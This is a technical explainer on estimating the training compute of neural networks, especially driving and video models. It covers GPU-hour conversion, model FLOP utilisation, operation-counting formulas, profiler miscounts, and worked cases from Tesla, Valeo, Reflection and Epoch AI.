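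The claimed 1.8 exaflops is more useful for estimating training compute. At that peak, the whole cluster could do about 6.5 × 10^21 operations in an hour if the networks trained in FP16 or BF16, or half as many if they trained in TF32.

### Chips that aren't GPUs

The formula for the peak rate applies to any chip, but other chipmakers often publish less than NVIDIA does. Tesla presented the Dojo D1's 362 teraFLOP/s in 2021 as a 16-bit rate, which is 16% above the A100's. But each D1 had only 440 megabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 gigabytes on an A100. Tesla joined 25 D1s into a single large module to get 11 gigabytes.

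Elon Musk cancelled Dojo in August 2025, but by late 2026 it was back in Tesla's plans as the D3. According to Tom's Hardware, the D3 will combine several smaller pieces of silicon with stacks of fast memory, so D3-hours probably won't be interchangeable with D1-hours. Tesla has not disclosed the chip's speed, its memory specifications or when it will be ready.

Tesla also plans to train on AI5, a chip it designed to run trained networks in cars and robots. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* reports that Musk said AI5 will go first to Tesla's humanoid robots and training clusters, while its cars keep AI4 for now. Volume production should begin in April 2027, so AI5 is unlikely to account for much of any training figure published before then.

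AI5's speed is hard to determine. Tesla doesn't publish a speed for AI4, so Tom's Hardware starts from the chip before it, whose official speed is 72 trillion operations a second. Musk once described AI4 as three to eight times as powerful as that chip, which gives 216 to 576 trillion. Tom's Hardware then multiplies by 40, Musk's figure for the improvement from AI4 to AI5, to get 8,640 to 23,040 trillion.

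That is probably too high for a peak rate. Musk's factor of 40 multiplies an eightfold increase in computing capability by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon, and only the eightfold increase clearly belongs in the formula. Eight is also closer to Musk's more recent statement that AI5 has about 10 times AI4's raw computing power. Multiplying AI4's range by 8 to 10 gives about 1,700 to 5,800 trillion operations a second. For comparison, the B200 does 4,500 trillion a second on dense matrices of 8-bit integers.

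These operations are also the wrong kind for estimating training compute. The starting rate of 72 trillion is for 8-bit integer operations, but training normally needs floating-point operations, which AI5 may perform much more slowly. The chip will draw between 250 and 800 watts depending on the application, so it may run at a different clock speed in a data centre than in a robot. Converting AI5 chip-hours into FLOP will require a floating-point rate from Tesla for the data-centre version.

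## Converting GPU-hours into operations

The hardware method estimates training compute from how long the chips ran:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

The 3,600 turns hours into seconds. Utilisation is often the hard part, because many developers don't report it.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, applies the method to Image GPT, an image-generating network. Its developers reported roughly 2,500 V100-days but no number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the network in 2020. The V100's tensor cores have a peak of 125 teraFLOP/s in that format. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 2,500 × 24 × 3,600 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

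### What utilisation measures

Utilisation in this formula means model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. It compares the operations a run needs with what its chips could have done at peak rate:

MFU = (operations per example × examples per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak rate per chip)

The operations per example cover one forward and one backward pass, and engineers calculate them from the network's structure. Suppose eight A100s process 100 examples a second, and each example needs 10 trillion operations. The run then needs 1,000 teraFLOP/s. The chips' peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 8 × 312 = 2,496 teraFLOP/s, so the MFU is 1,000 / 2,496, or about 40%.

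The "GPU utilisation" shown in monitoring software is roughly the share of time in which the chip is doing any work, which is different from MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that it can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for memory may still register as busy. A developer who reports GPUs running at 95% almost certainly means this measure, and putting 0.95 into the formula would overstate the compute, probably by a factor of two or more.

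Some utilisation figures also include recomputed operations. The backward pass uses each layer's intermediate results from the forward pass, and with video these can fill a chip's memory. Many developers therefore discard them and run the forward pass again during the backward pass. If a forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, so an ordinary training step takes 3F and a step with full recomputation takes 4F. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts the extra F and can be a third higher than MFU for the same run.

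Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) describe a case from NVIDIA, where they work, in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. A team trained a world model with 8 billion parameters on 256 GB200s, a version of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, but counters inside the chips indicated 34%. When the engineers included the recomputed forward pass in the software's count, the reported figure rose to 33%. Using 26% to convert the run's chip-hours into operations estimates the operations the training needed, which is what "training compute" normally means. Using 33% estimates all the operations the chips carried out, including the recomputation.

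A reported MFU is also only as accurate as the operation count used to calculate it. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 H100s with a reported MFU of 54%, which seemed to make it one of the most efficient in the company. The counters showed 26%. The software had used a width for some layers that was four times too large, and with the correct width the MFU was 18%. A reported utilisation well above 50% is reason at least to check how the developer counted operations.

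The peak rate in the formula has to be the one the developer used to calculate MFU. In another NVIDIA run, on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of FP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone. The chips did about as much work per second as before, but the MFU went up because the peak for BF16 is lower. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the BF16 peak even for its FP4 runs. Multiplying one of those runs' percentages by the chip's FP4 peak would make the answer about four times too high.

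### Why chips fall short of their peak

A chip can fall short of its peak even when it only multiplies large matrices, because the peak is based on the top clock speed and chips lower their clocks to limit heat and power. In one such test by Pedersen and colleagues, an H100's clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, while the chip's 16-bit peak is based on 1,830. At the average speed, the chip would reach only 74% of its peak even if it were never idle.

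Memory is usually a bigger problem. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, counting the result, so the chip does nearly 700 operations for every number it moves. Adding them takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, so the arithmetic units are idle almost the whole time, waiting for data. Every network has some steps like this addition. Epoch AI notes that memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, which makes newer chips harder to keep busy.

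Training on many chips also takes time for communication, because each chip handles part of the data or part of the network and must exchange results with the others at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that one common way of splitting up a network's parameters adds about 10–15% overhead on 64 GPUs. If developers also divide the layers into four groups and put each group on different chips, the chips idle for another 15–25% of the time while they wait for work from their neighbours. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, running a job on randomly chosen servers can make it two to three times slower because the connections between them get congested.

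Mistakes can reduce utilisation as much as any of these factors, and outsiders are unlikely to detect them from the GPU-hours alone. An NVIDIA team training a robot model on 256 H100s had left on a debugging option that made the chips check every exchange over a slow connection. Turning it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

Adding chips doesn't have to lower MFU much, however. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) report that Llama 3 70B, a large language model, had an MFU in BF16 of 54.5% on 64 H100s and 53.7% on about 2,000. Long inputs may matter more for driving, since video produces so many tokens. When Meta lengthened the inputs of its largest Llama 3 model from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, it had to spread each input over 16 servers, and MFU fell from 41% to 38%.

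Small networks also use the chip inefficiently because they don't give it enough work. Tensor cores work on blocks of fixed size, so the software pads a matrix with zeros until it fits. According to Pedersen and colleagues, this padding adds 2–3% to the work on large, well-aligned matrices, but it can add more than 50% when a matrix is under 512 numbers wide. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43% for a small network that ranks recommendations, trained on six A800s (a variant of the A100 with the same 16-bit peak). That is unusually low because such networks spend much of their time looking up stored values. A small motion-forecasting network should reach a higher MFU, but 40% is not a safe guess for it.

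For years, camera networks were mostly convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across an image. Evidence on how fully these networks use GPUs conflicts. Epoch AI measured utilisation of 30% to 75% for several convolutional networks on single GPUs. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, write that convolutional networks like Tesla's get very poor utilisation on GPUs, without giving a number. Both could be right if they define utilisation relative to different peaks. A network that runs at half the V100's FP32 peak does about 7.9 teraFLOP/s, which is 6% of the same chip's tensor-core peak.

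### Feeding the chips with video

Before a GPU can train on a video clip, other parts of the system must fetch the file from storage, decompress it, crop and convert the images, and copy them to the GPU. CPUs do much of this work, and *Scalable and Performant Data Loading* (2025) identifies decoding and pre-processing as frequent bottlenecks. A driving network with seven or eight cameras needs several video streams for every example.

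*Training a Large Video Model on a Single Machine in a Day* (2023) reports that a server with eight GPUs could train on 400 to 500 clips a second, but a standard video pipeline delivered at most 100 to 120. The GPUs therefore ran at about a quarter of the network's own top speed, not a quarter of the chip's peak. If the network could reach an MFU of 40% with a full supply of clips, the slow pipeline would reduce it to 10%.

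The cause of low GPU utilisation can be hard to find. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) reports utilisation of 10–15%. Switching to a much larger neural network raised it to about 80%, which showed that the GPUs had been short of data. With the original one, holding part of the dataset in the servers' memory raised utilisation above 60%, which suggested that the network connection to storage was the bottleneck. But copying the data to local disks didn't help, because the CPUs were still converting every batch just before it was used.

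Tesla has described the same difficulty. In a 2022 talk covered in ServeTheHome's *Tesla Dojo Custom AI Supercomputer at HC34*, the company showed that a single host computer could supply the data for two of its networks, but that a third network needed more than one. Tesla therefore designed Dojo so that engineers could add computers just for loading and processing video. The head of the driving-model project at the Chinese carmaker XPeng told ChinaEVHome that "you can't solve training challenges just by buying GPUs", and that the key was the flow of data.

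### Hours billed and hours spent training

MFU normally covers only the time when training is under way. A published GPU-hour total may also include time lost to crashes, restarts and idling, which adds up on a large run.

The AI company Reflection gives an unusually full account in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It trained a language model on 6,144 GB300s, another Blackwell chip, for 21.9 days, or about 3.23 million GPU-hours. The MFU was 21% when everything worked, but the run had to recover from interruptions 103 times. After an interruption, the run typically took about ten minutes to complete its first new training step, and then 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Sometimes it crashed again before reaching that speed. With these slow periods included, the average MFU was 18%.

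That 18% average excludes time when no useful training happened. Reflection uses "goodput" for the share of elapsed time that contributed to the finished network, which was 77% for this run. The rest of the time went to detecting faults, restarting, redoing work lost since the last saved copy, and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Utilisation over all the hours the chips were occupied was about 18% × 77%, or 14%.

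With a utilisation of 14%, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting the operations from the size of the network and its training data gives about 3.3 × 10^24, which is close. A reader who knew only the chips and the hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have got 1.0 × 10^25, about three times too much.

Goodput can change within a single run. Reflection's engineers fixed several faults before the last fifth of the training steps, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. Smaller runs probably have higher goodput, since they have fewer chips that can fail. Reflection's run used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and left the others for spares and less important jobs. A company that rented whole racks for a similar run would pay for 12.5% more GPU-hours than the run used.

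### What to assume for a driving network

Measurements from tuned benchmarks are much higher than those from everyday work. Patel and Nishball used results from NVIDIA's cluster, where the MFU of GPT-3 in BF16 on 128 H100s rose from 34% to 54% during 2024 through better software alone. In FP8, MFU reached only 39.5%, but the FP8 peak is twice as high, so the chips trained the network nearly one and a half times as fast as in BF16.

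Everyday jobs seem to have lower MFU, even at NVIDIA. Pedersen and colleagues report an average MFU of 25% across 608 training jobs on H100s. A review of several of the company's large clusters found an MFU of about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% that the reviewers considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on language models for Turkish law, gives similar values for H100s, but leaves out the time spent saving and testing the networks.

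| Measurement | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, convolutional networks | Single GPUs | 30–75% |
| Epoch AI, typical for large runs | Many chips | 30–50% |
| Patel and Nishball, GPT-3 in BF16, end of 2024 | 128 H100s | 54% |
| Patel and Nishball, Meta's largest Llama 3 | About 16,000 H100s | 41% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, average of 608 jobs | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |
| *Mecellem Models*, median values | H100s | 19–21% |
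| Pedersen and colleagues, video world model | 256 GB200s | 26% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, including restart warm-up | 6,144 GB300s | 18% |
| *EvoSkillRec*, small ranking network | 6 A800s | 1.4% |

Measurements of utilisation on driving networks are hard to find. The closest match in the table is NVIDIA's world model, which generates images and video. Its utilisation was 26%, close to the average for the 608 jobs. Based on the recent measurements, 25% seems a better guess for a driving network than the 40% Epoch AI has suggested assuming for networks other than large language models. The true value could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 50%.

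*GAIA-1* (2023) describes Wayve's world model, a network that predicts driving video one token at a time, much as a language model predicts text. According to *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024), Wayve trained the main network for 15 days on 64 A100s and a second network, which turns the tokens back into video, for 15 days on 32 A100s. The total is 34,560 GPU-hours. If Wayve trained in 16-bit arithmetic, the compute was about 1 × 10^22 FLOP at 25% utilisation, and between 4 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 over the whole utilisation range.

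### Tesla's 70,000 GPU-hours

Tesla's 70,000 GPU-hours equal 252 million seconds of chip time. The table shows four combinations of chip, number format and utilisation. It uses Epoch AI's suggested 40% utilisation for the newer chips and 30% for the V100.

| Assumed chip and format | Peak, teraFLOP/s | Utilisation | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, FP32 | 15.7 | 30% | 1.2 × 10^21 |
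| V100, FP16 on tensor cores | 125 | 30% | 9.5 × 10^21 |
| A100, 16-bit on tensor cores | 312 | 40% | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| H100, 16-bit on tensor cores | 990 | 40% | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The highest estimate is 84 times the lowest, although the hours are the same in every row.

The figure dates from 2019, so the last two rows don't apply and the GPU was probably the V100. Tesla certainly bought some V100s, since Patel and Kostovic estimate that it had about 4,000 of them and 16,000 A100s in mid-2023. Some of the GPUs used in 2019 may have been older. If all the GPUs were P100s running in FP32, the first estimate would fall by about a third.

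Choosing between the two V100 rows is harder. Epoch AI advises assuming FP32 for work before 2019, when few researchers trained in FP16. From mid-2020, PyTorch, the software Karpathy's team used, could switch to FP16 automatically on suitable chips. Tesla's figure falls between those dates. Tesla's engineers could have set up FP16 training by hand, but tensor cores work well only with layers of suitable sizes, and Tesla's networks at the time were largely convolutional. The second V100 row is therefore probably near the top of the plausible range.

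Someone who finds the figure on Tesla's recruiting page today has no obvious reason to think of the V100. Assuming H100s gives an estimate 11 to 84 times as high as those in the V100 rows. Assuming B200s at 40% utilization would give 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 190 times the lowest estimate.

Knowing the year isn't always enough, either. When a developer doesn't name its chip, Epoch AI suggests using the average peak of the chips in that year's papers. Its FP16 average for 2019 is 420 teraFLOP/s, more than three times the V100's tensor-core peak. Google's TPUs probably raised that average, whereas Tesla's figure is for GPUs. With that average and 30% utilisation, the 70,000 hours come to 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about the same as in the impossible A100 row.

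The conversion also changes how Tesla's training compute compares with that of newer research. The first training stage of Yang and colleagues' older design took 4,134 A100-hours, a seventeenth of Tesla's total GPU-hours. In 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation, those hours amount to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, slightly more than Tesla's 48 networks took if they trained in FP32 on V100s.

### How far off an estimate can be

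Because the formula multiplies its inputs, their errors multiply as well. If we assume Tesla's figure is for V100s, the two possible peak rates differ by a factor of eight, and utilisation could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 40%, a factor of four. The lowest combination gives 4 × 10^20 FLOP and the highest gives 1.3 × 10^22, 32 times as much.

The geometric midpoint of that range is 2.2 × 10^21, and each extreme is a factor of 5.6 away. The guesses about format and utilisation would both have to be wrong in the same direction to reach an extreme, so quoting the full range overstates the uncertainty. The format is uncertain by a factor of 2.8 either way and the utilisation by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, you can combine these factors by adding the squares of their logarithms, taking the square root and converting back from the logarithm, which gives a factor of about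 3.5.

The errors in peak and utilisation probably aren't independent, and they partly offset each other. Tensor cores are harder to keep busy, so the higher peak is likely to come with lower utilisation. A V100 using its tensor cores at 10% gives 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP, only twice the 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP from one working in FP32 at 40%.

Epoch AI rates each estimate in its database by how close it should be to the true value. "Confident" estimates are meant to be within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, "Likely" estimates within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" estimates within a factor of 31. An estimate is Confident if the developer reported everything, or if only the utilisation is missing and the usual 30–50% applies. Further ambiguity can make an estimate Likely instead. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers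 didn't report the number format or whether they used tensor cores, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. GPT-4 is Speculative because its training time and hardware come from second-hand reports.

The Confident band may be too narrow for some recent runs. Assuming 40% utilisation for Reflection's run gives an estimate 3.1 times the counted value, just outside the band, even though the chip, the number of chips and the duration are all known. More estimates would fall within the band if estimators allowed for lower utilisation and checked whether the hours include restarts.

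Tesla's figure fits the Likely band if the estimate assumes the V100. An estimate that assumes the H100 is about 45 times the middle value of 2.2 × 10^21, which is outside even the Speculative band. If Tesla confirmed the chip and the number format, only the utilisation would be left to guess, and a range of 10% to 40% would fit within the Confident band.

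## Counting operations from the network and its data

The counting method doesn't need the chip, the number format or the utilisation. It uses the structure of the network and the amount of data that went through it:

training compute = operations in one forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes over the data

An epoch is one pass over the whole dataset. Training for four epochs on a million video clips takes four million forward passes, since repeated clips count each time. Some papers instead give the number of training steps and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed per parameter update. Steps times batch size already includes the repeats, so multiplying by the number of epochs as well would overcount the passes.

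Epoch AI recommends counting operations rather than using the hardware method when there is enough information for both, because utilisation is hard to guess. However, few papers state the number of operations in a forward pass, so you usually have to work it out from a description of the layers.

### Why the factor is 3

A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 500 outputs has 500,000 parameters, one per connection. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to the total for an output. That makes 500,000 multiply-adds, or a million operations.

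The backward pass consists of two calculations, each taking as many operations as the forward pass. One finds how the network's error would change with each of the layer's parameters. The other finds how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which is needed to adjust the previous layer's parameters. Together they take two million operations, so the forward and backward passes take three million in total, or six per parameter.

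The first layer can skip the second calculation because no layer comes before it, but this hardly matters in a network with dozens of layers. Updating the parameters also takes arithmetic, but only once per batch, so it adds little unless the batches are very small. In *How to measure FLOP for Neural Networks empirically?*, Hobbhahn tested 13 image networks and found that the backward pass mostly took about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An appendix to Epoch AI's guide multiplies by 3.5 instead of 3, which gives a result 17% higher. The 3.5 is probably left over from an earlier estimate of the ratio, since the main text uses 3.

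The factor is lower for frozen parts of a network, whose parameters stay fixed during training. A frozen image encoder at the start of the network needs only a forward pass, so its factor is 1. If layers being trained come before the frozen part, training must still propagate gradients back through it, so its factor is 2. In either case, using 3 for the whole network would overstate the compute.

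### Fully connected layers and convolutions

The layer in the example above is fully connected. With N inputs and M outputs, it takes about 2·N·M operations per forward pass. Each output requires a few more, but these are negligible in large layers. Pedersen and colleagues cite an estimate that matrix multiplications account for 99.8% of the operations in one common type of transformer layer.

Each filter in a convolution is K pixels wide and K pixels high, and it covers all C channels of its input (three for a colour image, often hundreds deeper in the network). Producing one output value takes K²·C multiply-adds. If the image is H by W pixels and the filter moves S pixels at a time, the filter stops at about H·W/S² positions. With D filters, the forward pass takes about

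2 · K² · C · D · H · W / S² operations.

A convolutional layer has only K²·C·D parameters but uses each of them at every position, so counting two operations per parameter greatly underestimates its compute. For example, a layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, applied to a 320 by 512 pixel image with 64 channels, has about 37,000 parameters and takes 12 billion operations. Counting two operations per parameter would give 74,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 160,000.

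The operation count also depends on image size, while the number of parameters doesn't. MMClassification's *complexity analysis*, a tool for image networks, uses images of 224 by 224 pixels by default. The 320-by-512 images that Yang and colleagues used have 3.3 times as many pixels, and one of Tesla's five-megapixel frames has about 100 times as many. A convolutional network's operations per image grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so a count from a standard table can be far too low for a driving network.

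Cameras cause a similar problem because driving networks often run the same image encoder on every frame from every camera, which adds operations but no parameters. The older design of Yang and colleagues took 18 images per example, so a count based on one image would miss 94% of the encoder's operations.

### Transformers

A transformer splits its input into tokens and applies most of its parameters to each of them. Every parameter takes part in one multiply-add per token, so the forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about

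6 × parameters × tokens.

The token count here includes every token the network processes in training, counting repeats. Epoch AI's later documentation uses "training examples" instead of tokens in the formula, which works for language models if each token counts as an example. In driving, an example is usually a whole scene. Yang's older design had 2,880 tokens per scene, so entering the number of scenes would make the estimate 2,880 times too low.

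The shortcut leaves out one large set of multiplications, which involve no parameters. A transformer's attention step uses them to compare each token with the others and then combine information from them. A standard layer of width d, which represents each token as a list of d numbers, has about 12·d² parameters, so it takes 24·d² operations per token in the forward pass. With L tokens in the input, attention adds about 4·L·d operations per token, which is L/(6·d) of the work that the shortcut includes.

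That fraction is small for short inputs but not for video. Assuming a network width of 1,024, attention would add 15% for Yang's newer design (900 tokens), 47% for the older one (2,880 tokens) and 164% for the older one with all seven cameras (10,080 tokens). Some networks limit which tokens can attend to each other, which reduces the extra work.

Software can also miss the attention products. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes compute estimates from the tool calflops that had omitted them, so the researchers had to recompute the affected runs from a formula.

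The formula should count only the parameters used in arithmetic on each token. This excludes lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers, because a lookup takes no arithmetic. Some large models consist of many "experts", only a few of which process any given token, so the formula includes only the active ones.

Different parts of a driving network may also process different numbers of tokens. Yang's newer design sent 31% as many tokens into its main network as the older one but took 55% as many GPU-hours, probably in part because the encoder still had to process the same 18 images. Multiplying all the parameters by the number of tokens in the main network would not show that the encoder's workload stayed the same.

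*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) uses a more careful version of the shortcut, counting six operations for each active weight and adding three times any other substantial arithmetic in the forward pass. One small language model comes to 1.04 billion operations per token. For a budget of 15 billion tokens, the total is 1.56 × 10^19 FLOP. The paper describes its count as "not a hardware instruction count", since the chip may perform more or fewer operations than the formula gives.

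### A formula error worth a factor of 700

The table of layers in Epoch AI's guide gives the right formula for a convolution, but one of the guide's worked examples uses a different one. The example is a small network that takes sequences of 20 images, each 400 by 400 pixels with five channels. It applies 16 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, moving them two pixels at a time, then passes the result to an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one image to the next.

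With the formula from the table, the convolution takes 2 × 5² × 5 × 16 × 400 × 400 / 2², or 1.6 × 10^8, operations per image. The worked example uses H²·W² instead of K²·H·W, so it squares the image size and leaves out the filter size. Its result, 1.0 × 10^12, is 6,400 times the correct count.

The LSTM takes 1.3 × 10^9 operations per image. The guide omits it from the total because the convolution seems much larger, but with the correct formula the LSTM accounts for almost 90% of the operations. For ten epochs of 12,800 sequences, the guide calculates 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 700 times the correct total of about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP.

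A rough check would have revealed this error. The convolution applies its 2,000 parameters at 200 by 200 positions, so it uses each parameter 40,000 times per image. To match the guide's figure, it would have to use each parameter 256 million times on an image that contains only 800,000 numbers.

In May 2026, the layer table in Epoch AI's database documentation had the same mistake, this time in the formula itself, so it is worth checking that any convolution formula taken from there contains K. Both of Epoch AI's tables also have an extra factor of C in the formula for transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image. With 64 channels, this makes the operation count 64 times too high.

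The guide's other worked example has a smaller error. It estimates 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for the original transformer, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Each attention head in that network takes in all 1,024 numbers that represent a token, but the guide uses an input size of 64. Correcting this raises the total by about a third, to 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

A matching parameter count is weak evidence that the operation count is right. The later documentation seems to confirm the example only because two errors roughly cancel. The example's parameters add up to 210 million, close to the 213 million that the 2017 paper reported, but its attention layers have about 53 million too few parameters, and it counts a single shared table of word vectors three times, which adds 61 million.

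### Why profilers miscount

A profiler is software that counts a network's operations automatically, but two profilers can give very different counts for the same network.

The most common difference between counts is a factor of two, because many profilers count a multiply-add as one operation. MMEngine's *FlopAnalyzer* does so, and its documentation says that "Flop is not a well-defined concept". In the PyTorch developer forum thread *The "Ideal" PyTorch FlOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, one user noticed that another developer's counter returned the number of multiply-adds. Doubling its output made it agree with the XLA compiler's counter.

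Researchers use the same convention in their papers. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that computer vision papers count a multiply-add as one operation, so it doubles their figures. Driving networks grew out of computer vision, so a driving paper that gives a figure in "FLOPs" may use the same convention and is worth checking. A quick way to test a profiler is to run it on a single fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. If it returns about one million, it is counting multiply-adds, and its results need doubling.

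Other errors are harder to correct. Hobbhahn found that one NVIDIA profiler counted a single operation 16 times in one network and missed operations in others. For some networks, its count for 64 images wasn't 64 times its count for one, as it should have been. Measured utilisation was around 4% for MobileNet and EfficientNet, two networks designed to need little arithmetic. Hobbhahn suspected another miscount, but the low utilisation may be partly real, since these networks do little arithmetic for each number they move to or from memory.

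The profilers Hobbhahn tried mostly handled only the forward pass, but the newer *FlopCounterMode* in PyTorch can also count the backward pass. It applies a stored formula to the size of each operation's inputs. An ordinary operation without a stored formula counts as zero, so the total can be too low with no obvious sign of error. Developers of driving networks often write custom operations to combine views from several cameras, and they have to supply the formulas for these themselves.

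Software that developers use every day can also miscount operations. Besides the miscount described earlier, which made one job's utilisation appear to be 54%, Pedersen and colleagues found a second in NVIDIA's training software. In models that mix several types of layer, the software treated every layer as the same compute-heavy type, and reported a utilisation of 25% when counters in the chips indicated 16%. After engineers gave each type its own formula, the software reported about 18% for a similar model, and the chips' counters indicated slightly over 18%. The two miscounts affected 82 of the 608 jobs in the study.

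### Valeo's video models

One of the most detailed counts for a driving network comes from Valeo, a French car parts maker. For *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a family of world models that continue a driving video from its first frame. They did more than 200 training runs with models of 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters and used the results to plan a 9-billion-parameter model.

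Each sample is a clip of 25 frames from the front camera, at 320 by 416 pixels. The training data contains about 6.3 million different clips, and the longest runs used 28 million samples, so they went through the data about 4.5 times. The operation count for those runs has to use 28 million, because a repeated clip takes as much arithmetic as a new one.

The team counted the operations in the forward pass with the profiler thop and multiplied by three. For the 9-billion-parameter model and 10 million clips, they got 1.438 × 10^9 teraFLOP, which is 1.438 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 144 teraFLOP per clip.

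It is unclear whether the team counted each multiply-add as two FLOP. Ultralytics' *THOP*, a maintained version of the same profiler, returns multiply-adds, so the team would have had to double its output to get FLOP. The transformer shortcut can help check whether they did. Before training, a separate encoder compresses each clip to seven frames of 40 by 52 positions. If the model groups these into two-by-two squares, as is usual for this type of transformer, each clip becomes 3,640 tokens. The shortcut then gives 6 × 9 billion parameters × 3,640 tokens, or 197 teraFLOP per clip.

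The published 144 is somewhat below that, which makes sense because some of the model's parameters process a clip's noise level and don't apply separately to each token. If 144 were a count of multiply-adds, the true figure would be 288, almost 50% more than the shortcut gives. Attention couldn't account for the difference, because each token attends only to others in its own frame or at its own position in other frames. So the team probably doubled the profiler's output, although the two-by-two grouping is a guess.

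Besnier and colleagues left the frozen encoder, which comes from the general video generator Wan, out of their scaling analysis. Running the encoder takes only a forward pass, and a developer could run it once per clip and save the results. The analysis also omits the compute used to train the encoder, which matters if the aim is to count all the compute behind the finished model.

#### From operations back to GPU-hours

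Dividing the count by a chip's speed gives an estimate in GPU-hours. The team trained in BF16, for which the H100's dense peak is 990 teraFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 1.438 × 10^21 FLOP takes about 1,000 H100-hours. At 25%, which is probably more realistic, it takes about 1,600.

The team chose 9 billion parameters because that was the largest size they could train on a server with four H100s. On that server, 1,000 GPU-hours would take ten and a half days, and 1,600 would take almost 17. The actual run used 12 million samples instead of 10 million, which increases the GPU-hours and training times by a fifth.

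Later stages of training add more operations. The team trained the 9-billion-parameter model for another 180,000 steps to let users control the car's path in the generated video. In the first 60,000, they trained only the small part that takes in the path. This part feeds into every block of the model, so the error still had to travel back through the frozen blocks, and the factor for these steps is about 2. If the batches held 16 to 64 clips, the sizes the team tried in the first stage, the 180,000 steps would have taken between 4 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The upper figure is nearly as much compute as the main run took.

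The experiments may have taken more compute than the final model. If the team had divided 200 runs of 10 million samples each evenly among the 11 smaller sizes, the total would have been about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or five to six times the compute of the planned final run. The real total was probably lower, because developers tend to do fewer runs at the larger sizes.

#### The forecast

The count was part of a forecast. From the smaller runs, the team fitted a formula for the validation loss, which measures a model's error on clips it didn't train on:

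loss = 0.0522 + 0.5955 × C^(−0.154)

C is the training compute in teraFLOP. The formula predicted a loss of 0.0753 for the large model after 10 million samples. The measured loss was 0.0781 after 12 million samples, and the team reports a 3.6% error. That error is small for a model eight times as large as any in the fit, but the comparison slightly favors the formula because the model had trained for longer than the forecast assumed.

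A 3.6% error in forecasting the loss can mean a much larger percentage error in compute, and so in GPU-hours, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. The team fitted a curve to the large run itself, and on that curve the model would reach a loss of 0.0753 only after about 160 million samples, 16 times as many as planned. The team thinks the shortfall came from a lower learning rate, meaning smaller changes to the parameters at each step, which they needed to keep the large model's training stable.

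### When the two methods disagree

European guidance on AI models accepts both operation counts and hardware-based estimates. Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with enough published detail, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Such models are probably easier to estimate than average, however. For Reflection's language model, the hardware estimate, which assumed 40% utilisation, was three times the operation count.

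A good way to compare the methods is to calculate the utilisation that each count implies for the reported hours. If the large Valeo run had taken 2,000 H100-hours for 10 million samples, the implied utilisation would be 20%, which is plausible. Utilisation above 100% is impossible, and a figure above about 60% or below 5% is a reason to look for a mistake. If the small network from Epoch AI's example had taken 15 minutes to train on one A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the guide's count would imply a utilisation of 2,800%. The corrected count would imply 4%, which is believable for such a small network.

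The size of the disagreement often points to the cause.

| Disagreement | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Count is half what it should be | The profiler or paper counted a multiply-add as one operation |
| Count is a third of what it should be | It covers only the forward pass |
| Count is too low by the number of cameras or frames | It includes a shared image encoder only once |
| Count is too low by a factor of thousands | It uses scenes instead of tokens, or parameters instead of the convolution formula |
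| Count is off by the number of epochs | It leaves out repeated data, or includes it twice |
| Hardware estimate is twice what it should be | It uses the peak rate for sparse matrices |
| Hardware estimate is a third too high | The utilisation figure includes recomputed operations |
| Hardware estimate is too high by an irregular factor | The hours include idle time, failed runs or other networks, or the assumed utilisation is too high |

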